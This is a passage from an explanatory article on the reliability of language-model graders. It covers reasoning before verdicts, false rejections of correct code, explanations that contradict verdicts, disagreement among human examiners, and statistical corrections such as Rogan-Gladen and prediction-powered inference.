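| Written criteria | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Answer from a stronger model as reference | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

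Reasoning before giving a verdict raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and took less than twice as much computation. Most of these pairs test preference, meaning which response people would rather have. The reasoning category comes closest to testing correctness because it pairs sound solutions to mathematics and coding problems with faulty ones. Accuracy in that category rose by 19 points. On safety questions, written criteria worked better than reasoning, probably because the right verdict depends on a policy that the model can't work out for itself. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50 percent on hard chat and safety, which is no better than chance.

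In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent graders' preferences are. The graders compared six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. A grader is inconsistent on a pair if its verdict on the two answers changes when their order is swapped. GPT-OSS-120B became somewhat more consistent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. Having a grader write its criteria once for each question, then apply them to every pair, cut this inconsistency by 16.1 percent. Feng and colleagues infer that graders otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next.

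Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, but among the 13 models tested, the less consistent ones tended to have higher error rates on labelled pairs (a correlation of 0.89 between inconsistency and error rate).

These experiments don't isolate the order of the two fields. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly and added a third format with no explanation. Two graders, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether responses to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria, which is closer to marking against a checklist than to choosing the preferred response. The study checked their decisions against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

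Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight combinations of grader, answering model and subject. This is weak evidence, because if the three formats were equally good, a given format would still come top in five or more of eight independent comparisons about 9 percent of the time. Graders were also more lenient when they gave the verdict first than when they explained first, so they missed fewer criteria that a response had met but passed more that it hadn't. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader may write an inaccurate explanation and then base a wrong verdict on it.

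The two sets of results may differ because the texts differ in length and purpose. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen 3 models write at length before the verdict, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes. A brief explanation in a form may just restate a first impression. In the earlier test with false references, GPT-4o's verdicts also got worse when it had to reason first. An evaluator who wants more accurate verdicts is therefore more likely to get them by choosing a capable reasoning model than by adding an explanation field.

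### Asking for faults

A request for an explanation can affect the verdict even when the explanation comes second. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second prompt also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, for an explanation and a corrected program.

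The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
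| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

GPT-4o changed the most. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, it rejected 43 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 120 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. In total, its wrong verdicts rose from 47 to 120 out of 328.

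GPT-4o gave its verdicts before it wrote the explanations, so the explanations can't have caused these rejections. But a model processes the whole prompt before it answers, and instructions for explaining and fixing a fault may imply that there is one.

Asking for an explanation alone increased false rejections by GPT-4o and Llama on all three benchmarks, reduced them for Mistral on all three, and had no clear effect on the other two models. The longest prompt produced more false rejections than the shortest for every model on every benchmark, though some of these increases may be noise. In a later experiment with the longest prompt, Jin and Chen report rates of 25.0 and 30.1 percent for Gemini on HumanEval and MBPP, which would eliminate its increase. The rates for GPT-4o and Llama stayed within 3 percentage points of those in the table, so their increases look real.

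Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the grader gave. In nearly half (48.2 percent), the grader made a broad claim that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1 percent, it relied on a requirement that was not in the task. In 13.2 percent, it wrongly reported a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and in 11.7 percent it misread the task.

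### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

In the same study, GPT-4o checked whether each explanation supported the verdict beside it, without judging the program. It found 61 contradictions in its own outputs, 147 in Gemini's, 98 in Llama's and 158 in Mistral's. Each model produced more than 2,800 outputs with the two prompts that mention an explanation, so roughly 2 to 6 percent of these outputs contained contradictions. The rate per explanation is probably higher, because the longest prompt required an explanation only after a "no". About 166 other Gemini explanations were too vague or mixed to support either verdict.

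In 93 percent of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected a program that its explanation described as correct, whereas in 88 percent of Gemini's, it accepted a program while describing a fault. Some of the Gemini cases may be acceptances with a minor reservation, and Jin and Chen report no human check of GPT-4o's labels.

An explanation that agrees with the verdict is not evidence that the verdict is right. In seven of eight combinations, Zhang and colleagues found more agreement when the verdict came first. This would be expected if the model writes its explanation to fit a verdict it can no longer change. In the invented coat example, the grader wrongly rejects the answer, and its explanation that equal percentages cancel is fully consistent with that rejection.

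A correct verdict can also come with a wrong diagnosis. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, GPT-4o judged that their explanations identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures may understate how useful the explanations are. One program was supposed to count the digits of a number but stopped when the remaining number reached 12 instead of 0. The explanation pointed to that condition, so a programmer could have used it to fix the bug, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

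A grader that gives marks instead of a yes or no can find a mistake and still deduct the wrong number of marks for it. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems. The models received a reference solution with a marking scheme, analysed the student's steps and then gave a score. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's mark on 37.9 percent of the answers and was at least two marks out on 26.3 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 was at least two marks out on 48.7 percent. A second person who marked 50 of the answers matched the expert on 82 percent of them and was never two marks out, so vague marking rules can't explain most of the models' errors.

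Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how serious an error was, and the model often gave partial credit for work after a calculation mistake where the marking scheme allowed none. In 20, the model was too lenient about a gap in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. An auditor has to compare the marks with the scheme to catch the first kind of grading error, because the model may have described the student's mistake accurately.

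The models graded answers written by other models more accurately than those written by students. Gemini was off by at least two marks on 12.8 percent of the models' answers and 28.7 percent of the students' answers. The results for students therefore probably overstate the problem for ordinary benchmarks.

### Explanations that change with a label

An explanation can agree with its verdict and still leave out what produced it, just as answering models' explanations left out the hints. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether graders' explanations do this by using labels that should not affect the verdict. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters chose the better of two summaries of a document. In most trials, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one as written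 by a language model and the other as written by an older kind of program, and could then change the labels without changing the texts.

In one test, the grader first judged the summaries with the labels swapped and then saw the labels corrected. With an ordinary prompt, the five models changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Tapwal and colleagues then tried a procedure that makes the grader collect its evidence first:

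1. The grader writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports each note with a quotation or a reference to an exact passage.
2. It can no longer change the notes, and it scores each summary from them alone.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and justifies the verdict from the notes.

Only 5 to 22 percent of the verdicts changed with this procedure. The procedure resembles the extractor that had to quote the response, except that here no separate program checks that the quotations are real.

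The high rate for the ordinary prompt calls for some caution. The summaries were equivalent, but without labels the graders almost never called a tie, so their first choices must have been close to arbitrary and easy to overturn. A clearly right or wrong answer would leave less room for a label to matter. None of the conditions asked a grader to reconsider without new labels, so some graders may have changed their verdicts just because they were asked again. When graders with the ordinary prompt were shown swapped labels from the start, their choices hardly shifted towards the summary the labels favoured. The experiment therefore shows that these verdicts were unstable more clearly than it shows that the labels determined them.

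Tapwal and colleagues also tried an intermediate prompt that told graders to consider the same four criteria before deciding, and 76 to 82 percent of verdicts still changed. But the output format printed in the paper begins with the verdict and has no field for notes, so the graders may not have written any analysis first. If they didn't, the result is not evidence against writing an analysis before the verdict.

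The graders' explanations also changed when their verdicts did not. The paper gives the average difference between two explanations of the same verdict as 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, explanations that far apart would be largely opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe, so the size of the effect is doubtful. A separate test, in which the researchers padded one summary with repetition, gave more plausible differences of 0.14 to 0.18. With the ordinary prompt, 30 to 55 percent of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. When the graders had to settle on their evidence first, the share fell to between 15 and 26 percent.

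These results come from small models judging preferences between summaries, so the rates may differ for a strong model that compares a short answer with a key. The procedure is still worth copying because it records the evidence the grader gathered before it had a verdict to justify.

### Two examiners, one answer

People also give very different marks to the same answer, and their reasons can show why. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners from the Thai bar marked the same 15 essay answers to questions in company and partnership law. Each worked alone with the question, a model answer and the official marking rule. Examiner A gave one answer 1.0, while B gave it 7.0 and C gave it 8.0.

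In their comments, all three examiners agreed that the candidate had reached the right conclusions. This rules out two explanations that the marks alone suggest, that examiner A thought the conclusion was wrong or that examiner A had misread the answer. The model answer relied on section 1023/1 of the code, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The candidate discussed good faith but cited only the general rule in section 1023.

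The examiners disagreed about how the marking rule applies to this omission. Under the rule, an answer with a correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 marks if its reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The rule doesn't specify which band applies when the reasoning is sound in substance but leaves out a decisive section. Examiner A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable, while Examiners B and C treated it as a flaw in good reasoning.

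Averaging the three marks would give 5.3, which falls in the "acceptable" band that none of the examiners chose. Another examiner wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they would also have to choose how to read the rule. Whoever is responsible for the rule has to decide how to treat a missing citation, and the examiners then have to re-mark every affected answer.

The same gap in the rule accounts for most of the examiners' disagreement. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for numerical marks and more than two graders. Alpha was 0.36 over all 15 answers but 0.73 without the three that had this omission. Three answers, all to one question, are too few to show how often marking rules have gaps like this. Examiner A also didn't read the rule entirely consistently, giving the third of these answers 2.0, just above the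 band for unusable reasoning.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the same material to 26 model graders. On the three disputed answers, 22 gave average marks close to those of examiners B and C, three fell in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano gave marks close to examiner A's. An evaluator who looked only at how well the models agreed could easily miss that the rule was open to dispute. Choosing the model that best matches the examiners' average would also tend to select one that follows the majority reading of the rule.

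Some of the models' grading faults can be found by reading their comments, but others can't. GPT-5.4 Mini described the reasoning in the disputed answers as wrong or incomplete but placed it in the "good" band. Anyone who compares the comment with the rule can see the contradiction. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote coherent legal analyses but gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, a pattern that is obvious from a list of the marks but not from any single analysis.

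### Using the analysis in an audit

An auditor can use the grader's analysis to settle a dispute when the analysis contains a claim that can be checked against the answer, the question or the marking rule. If a grader rejects answer B on the coat item on the grounds that equal percentages cancel, the auditor can show that the rejection is wrong with one multiplication. An auditor can also compare a quotation with the answer, or look in the task for a requirement the grader cites. The second check would expose the 14.1 percent of false rejections in the code study that relied on invented requirements. The analyses also reveal disputes over the marking rule, like the one between the Thai examiners, though the auditor may need to refer these to someone with the authority to settle them.

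When the answer is a program, more of the grader's analysis can be checked automatically. For each rejection, Jin and Chen ran the original program and the grader's corrected version on the benchmark's tests and some additional ones. They reversed the rejection if both programs passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. On HumanEval, the average false rejection rate fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent, and false acceptances rose slightly for most of the models. But the benchmark's tests can identify most correct programs without a grader, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work where no such tests exist.

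Other disputes need a fresh judgement. A vague claim that the logic is wrong gives the auditor nothing to check. If an explanation contradicts its verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Acceptances are harder to audit than rejections, because a grader can justify a rejection by naming one fault for the auditor to confirm, whereas an acceptance implies that there are no faults, which a few sentences can't establish. The analysis is also poor evidence of whether a label or the wording of the prompt influenced the grader, because the grader may have left that out.

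The second grader should see the question, the answer, the marking rule and any reference answer, but not the first verdict or analysis. The experts who validated GPQA worked under a similar restriction. If the second grader is a model, the auditor should also remove labels that identify who wrote the answer. Once the second verdict is recorded, the auditor can compare the two analyses and look for the first claim on which they differ.

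## Testing a grader against human labels and correcting the score

An automatic grader can mark thousands of answers, and people can label a few hundred of the same answers. Comparing the grader's verdicts with the human labels shows how often the grader is wrong and in which direction. An evaluator can then correct the overall score without knowing which of the other verdicts are wrong.

### Drawing the sample

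The simplest sample is a random draw from the tested model's answers, but a strong model gives few wrong ones. If it is right 95 percent of the time, 100 random answers contain about five wrong ones, so each one the grader accepts raises the estimated false acceptance rate by about 20 percentage points. To collect 50 wrong answers, people would have to label about 1,000 answers.

To include more wrong answers in the labelled sample, an evaluator can look where they are likely to be, such as among the answers that the grader rejects. Answers that two graders mark differently are also worth labelling, because at least one grader must be wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) sampled this way in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* to test FactForm, their own model grader, on 998 answers to general-knowledge questions. People labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed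 with any of three other model graders, and 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831.

A sample like this has a larger share of difficult cases than the full set, so each label needs a weight. Each of the 233 random answers represents 831 / 233 = 3.57 answers, and each of the 167 disputed answers represents only itself. If a grader was wrong on 80 of the disputed answers and 7 of the random ones, the unweighted error rate would be 87 / 400, or 21.8 percent. The weighted rate would be (80 + 7 × 3.57) / 998, or 10.5 percent, which is the better estimate for the full set.

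### Labelling it blind

Annotators should not see the grader's verdict, since a plausible verdict can sway them. Feng and colleagues recorded all the graders' scores before the labelling began. Two annotators then worked independently, seeing only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. With only one annotator, labelling mistakes would look like grader errors, and there would be no measure of agreement to show how clear the task was. The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled their 44 disagreements. In the final labels, 272 answers were correct, 112 were wrong, and 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

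Whether annotators should see the reference answer depends on what the test is for. The annotators for *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents remember long tasks, saw it. Their labels can show whether the grader compares answers with the reference well, but are likely to miss errors in the reference itself. The annotators for FactForm did not see it, and they found many correct answers that the references had missed. By a weighted estimate, about 30 percent of the answers labeled incorrect in the dataset were factually correct, while only about 4 percent of those labeled correct were wrong.

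### Why agreement and kappa can mislead

Suppose people label 95 of 100 answers correct. A grader that passes every answer agrees with them 95 percent of the time, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also warns that raw agreement can be misleading when a grader accepts most answers.

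Kappa catches this case, but it also varies, sometimes by a lot, with the proportion of answers that are correct. Let s be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The table shows one grader, with s = 0.85 and f = 0.032, marking answers from three models of different accuracy.

| True accuracy of the model | Agreement with people | Kappa | s − f |
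|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 72% | 88.3% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 95% | 85.6% | 0.35 | 0.82 |

The grader's rates of accepting correct answers and wrong answers stay the same throughout, yet its kappa falls from 0.82 to 0.35. An evaluator who compared the kappas would wrongly conclude that the grader had become much worse. The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, does not change with the model's accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

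Kappa also changes with the number of grades. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B marked school pupils' short science answers. Its kappa against the expert labels was 0.51 with two grades, correct and incorrect, and 0.34 with five grades, which included "partially correct" and "contradictory". A grader with a low kappa on a fine scale may therefore still do reasonably well on a yes-or-no decision.

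### A grader that was too strict

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. The questions and the National Fire Agency's official answers came from a government petition portal. GPT-4o answered the questions and graded its own answers against the official ones. Two members of the team rated the answers independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The table gives the results as percentages of all the answers.

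| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

The grader and the people agree on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3 percent of the answers. Chance agreement is 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 = 0.553, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74, which researchers commonly call substantial agreement. But the grader scores the model at 62.1 percent, compared with 72.0 percent from the people.

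The errors don't cancel because nearly all of them are false rejections. The grader accepts 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85 of the correct answers and 0.9 / 28.0 = 0.032 of the wrong ones, the same rates as in the earlier table. The estimate of f is the less certain of the two because it rests on few answers. In a sample of 300, for example, 0.9 percent would be about three answers.

The grader was probably strict partly because its instructions were to accept an answer only if it was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". Chae and colleagues found that it rejected some answers for giving less detail than the official one, and others for giving more. People accepted both kinds when the facts were right. The few answers the grader wrongly accepted included general ones that left out a specific body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

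### Correcting the score

The two rates are enough to work back from the graded score to the true one. Let θ be the model's true accuracy and p the share of its answers that the grader accepts. The accepted answers are a share s of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones:

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = (s − f)θ, and so

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. For GPT-4o's legal answers, the correction gives (0.621 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032) = 0.72. It has to give this result because the rates come from those same answers.

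The formula is useful for answers that people haven't labelled. Suppose the same grader accepts 70 percent of a second model's answers. If the rates are the same for this model, its true accuracy is (0.70 − 0.032) / 0.818, or about 82 percent.

A grader's errors can raise some scores and lower others. They cancel when the false rejections equal the false acceptances, which happens at

θ = f / (f + 1 − s)

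The legal grader's errors cancel at a true accuracy of about 18 percent, so it scores any model above that too low. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Its errors cancel at 75 percent, so it scores models below that too high and models above it too low. Grading errors also shrink the gap between two models, multiplying it by s − f. A true gap of 10 points becomes 8.2 points with the legal grader and 6 points with the grader in the example.

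### When error rates don't carry over

The 82 percent estimate depends on the grader having the same error rates on both models. Graders tend to accept a larger share of wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones, and in the riddle benchmark they accepted 9 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers. If the grader accepts the second model's wrong answers at that rate, f is 0.09 and the model's corrected accuracy is (0.70 − 0.09) / (0.85 − 0.09), or about 80 percent.

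That change is small because only about a fifth of the model's answers are wrong. A change in s affects the corrected score much more. If the second model writes answers that are closer in detail to the official ones, the grader might accept 92 percent of its correct answers. The corrected score would then be about 75 percent instead of 82 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison between two models can go badly wrong. Two model graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma 3's true lead in accuracy over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points. The table shows its estimated lead in points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

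| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared rates increases the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B. The intervals for this correction exclude zero, so the wrong conclusion looks statistically significant. Using separate rates removes this false certainty but makes the intervals too wide to be useful.

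The cause is the division by s − f. An error of one point in the numerator becomes 1.25 points in the result when s − f is 0.8, and 10 points when it is 0.1. For Gemma 3's biology answers, s − f was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5.

Fiedler recommends checking that s − f is large enough and similar for both models before using the formula to compare them. In biology, both checks would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the results of both checks looked fairly good, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. Yet the correction with shared rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Good results on these checks are therefore not enough to settle a close comparison.

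### Combining human labels with machine verdicts

A different approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the machine's score and adjusts it by the average difference between human and machine labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. The basic estimate is

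θ = p + (h − g)

where p is the share of the large set that the grader accepts, h is the share of the labelled sample that people accept, and g is the share of the same sample that the grader accepts.

The labelled sample from AMA-Bench can serve as an example. People judged 205 of 300 answers correct. The grader, Qwen3-32B, accepted 190 of those 205 and 7 of the 95 wrong ones, or 197 in all. Suppose, hypothetically, that it also marked another 2,000 answers drawn in the same way and accepted 1,340 of them, or 67.0 percent. The estimate is then

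0.670 + (205 − 197) / 300 = 0.697

Two things make this figure uncertain: the limited number of machine verdicts and the limited number of human labels. For each labelled answer, take the human label minus the machine's, which is 1 for the 15 false rejections, −1 for the 7 false acceptances and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 22/300 − (8/300)² = 0.0726. The 95 percent margin is

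1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 2,000 + 0.0726 / 300) = 0.037

The interval therefore runs from 66.0 to 73.3 percent. The next table compares it with other uses of the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 67.0% | 64.9 to 69.1 |
| The 300 human labels alone | 68.3% | 63.1 to 73.6 |
| Correction with s and f | 69.9% | 65.7 to 74.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 69.7% | 66.0 to 73.3 |
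| The same, with a weight of 0.71 | 69.3% | 66.0 to 72.6 |

The grader's own interval is the narrowest, but it is misleading because it ignores the grader's errors. Prediction-powered inference gives an interval about 30 percent narrower than the human-only one. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take roughly 600 labels, twice as many. More machine verdicts would help only a little. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 3.0 points, because the 300 human labels would still be the only evidence about the grader's errors.

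The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which controls how much the machine verdicts count:

θ = h + λ(p − g)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. Here, a λ of about 0.71 gives the narrowest interval. For a grader that barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and avoids dividing by a tiny s − f.

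In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, PPI++ correctly estimated the difference between the two models as within 1 point of zero. In biology, it identified the better model but estimated its lead at 14 to 15 points instead of 4.8. PPI++ was by far the safest method in that study, but it was not reliable when the grader was this poor.

The methods depend on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues show that the formula with s and f still works when the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers from the large set, provided that s and f stay the same. Basic prediction-powered inference instead needs a random or suitably weighted sample of the tested model's own answers, so each new model generally needs new human labels. Most versions also assume that the evaluator chose the sample without regard to the results already seen. An evaluator who labelled only the surprising verdicts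 and then treated them as a random sample would break that assumption.

Sometimes a grader isn't worth using. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of the same human labels: estimating the grader's error rates for the correction formula, or measuring the model's accuracy directly. They assume the grader is right equally often on correct and wrong answers. If it is right less than about 85 percent of the time, the corrected score is never more precise than the direct measurement, even with unlimited machine verdicts. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the correction helps only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, met the condition for the correction to be more precise.

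They also work out how many correct and wrong answers the labelled sample should contain to make the corrected score as precise as possible. For fairly accurate graders, the rule is approximately

wrong answers / correct answers = (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − s))

The legal grader mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, so testing it requires only about 28 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones, fewer than a random sample of GPT-4o's answers would contain. Testing a grader with s = 0.9 and f = 0.3 that accepts half of all answers requires about 173 wrong answers for every 100 correct ones. The evaluator can estimate s and f from a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers, though estimates from so few answers are very uncertain.

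### How one-sided errors can reverse a comparison

A strict grader is fair only if it is equally strict with every model. Suppose Model X is right 80 percent of the time and Model Y 75 percent, and the grader never accepts a wrong answer. If it rejects 42 percent of each model's correct answers, X scores 46.4 percent and Y scores 43.5 percent, so X still ranks first. If it rejects 42 percent of X's correct answers but only 30 percent of Y's, perhaps because Y's wording is closer to the references, X scores 46.4 percent and Y scores 52.5 percent, so Y wrongly ranks first.

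Feng and colleagues found a real reversal in a different comparison. They asked models how likely each of their own answers was to be correct, then compared that stated confidence with versions adjusted by a statistical rule. They judged each version by its Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the label (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

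The labels first came from exact matching, which accepts an answer only if it matches a listed reference after simple normalisation. Human labels for 141 of the answers showed that exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42 percent) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. It rejected paraphrases and valid answers missing from the reference list, and some references were partly wrong.

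In one example of the reversal, the model gave one of those 48 answers a confidence of 1.00, and a rule lowered it to 0.72.

| Label | Penalty for stated confidence, 1.00 | Penalty for adjusted confidence, 0.72 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: correct (1) | 0.00 | 0.08 | Stated |
| Exact matching: incorrect (0) | 1.00 | 0.52 | Adjusted |

When a grader marks a correct answer wrong, it favours whichever rule assigns that answer lower confidence. The adjusted confidences looked better than the stated ones by 0.239 with exact matching, but were worse by 0.103 (95 percent interval 0.033 to 0.166) with human labels on the same answers.

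Using the adjusted confidences would hurt a product that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Per 100 answers, the product would withhold 57 more correct answers and only 8 more wrong ones.

There is still little evidence that this happens widely. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on new questions, exact matching again favoured the adjusted version and human labels again favoured the stated one. But the gap under human labels was only 0.017, and its interval included zero. Looser matching only partly solves the problem. On the original answers, accepting any response that contains a reference answer reduced false rejections from 48 to 19, but it also marked 2 of the 26 wrong answers as correct.

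### When people disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. People make mistakes too, and on some tasks they legitimately disagree.

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, used written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Two people and a model grader, Sabiá-4, decided whether answers met individual marking criteria. They made 200 such decisions each:

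| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Grader and first person | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Grader and second person | 87.0% | 0.64 |

The human kappa of 0.82 is a practical ceiling, because a grader can't agree fully with two people who disagree with each other. Of the 200 decisions, the two people differed on 11, and the grader differed from one person on 21 and from the other on 26. With only two possible verdicts, the grader must disagree with one person on each of the 11, which accounts for 11 of its 47 disagreements. The other 36 must come from 18 decisions on which it contradicted both people. So most of its errors were on criteria that the people found clear, and Santos and colleagues report that it was usually too lenient. The 200 decisions cover only 11 exam questions, so the exact figures could easily differ on a larger set.

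On some tasks, a grader's agreement with human ratings depends more on who the raters are than on the choice of grader. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one grader, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' averages.

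Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random, and a consistency check would have found no problem. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader's did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary, so they were of little use for ranking the systems.

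Larger graders agreed more with the experts but not more with the crowdworkers. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The two groups also worked under different conditions, since the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's first scores, which would tend to bring their ratings together.

Such a large gap is unlikely for most benchmark items, because checking a numerical answer leaves far less room for opinion than rating style. It is more likely for essays, legal answers and explanations, where a panel's training and instructions affect what counts as good. On these tasks, a claim that a grader "agrees with humans" means little unless the humans are identified.

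### Which verdicts people should check

The labelled sample shows where further human checking will find the most errors. In the fire-safety study, the grader rejected 37.9 percent of the answers, and people disagreed with 28 percent of those rejections (10.8 percent of all answers). It accepted the other 62.1 percent, and people disagreed with only 1.4 percent of those acceptances (0.9 percent of all answers). If people reviewed only the rejections, they would read 38 percent of the answers and correct 92 percent of the grader's errors. The score would rise from 62.1 to 72.9 percent, close to the human figure of 72.0. For a lenient grader such as Sabiá-4, reviewing acceptances would be better.

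Unclear verdicts deserve a human check too. Some graders can reply that they cannot judge an answer. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, 79 to 89 percent of such answers were correct. Counting all of these answers as wrong would have unfairly lowered the score, and leaving them out would have removed mostly correct answers.

Another method is to run the grader several times and refer answers to a person when its verdicts vary. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and accepted the majority verdict only if enough runs agreed. Raising the required level of agreement increased accuracy on the answers the grader still graded from 77.4 to 81.1 percent, but reduced the share it graded from 98.2 to 85.6 percent.

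For every 1,000 answers, people would take over another 126, of which the machine had marked about 60 wrongly. That is nearly half, about twice the rate for a random selection. But about 162 wrong verdicts would remain among the 856 answers that the machine still graded, because it made the same mistake on those in most or all of its runs. Only a random check of the verdicts that look certain can show how many such errors there are.

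The evaluator also has to apply the same referral rule to every model. If people review the rejected answers of only one model, its score can rise but not fall. The labels from referred answers can replace the machine's verdicts, but they can't be used as a random sample to estimate s and f.

### What to report beside a score

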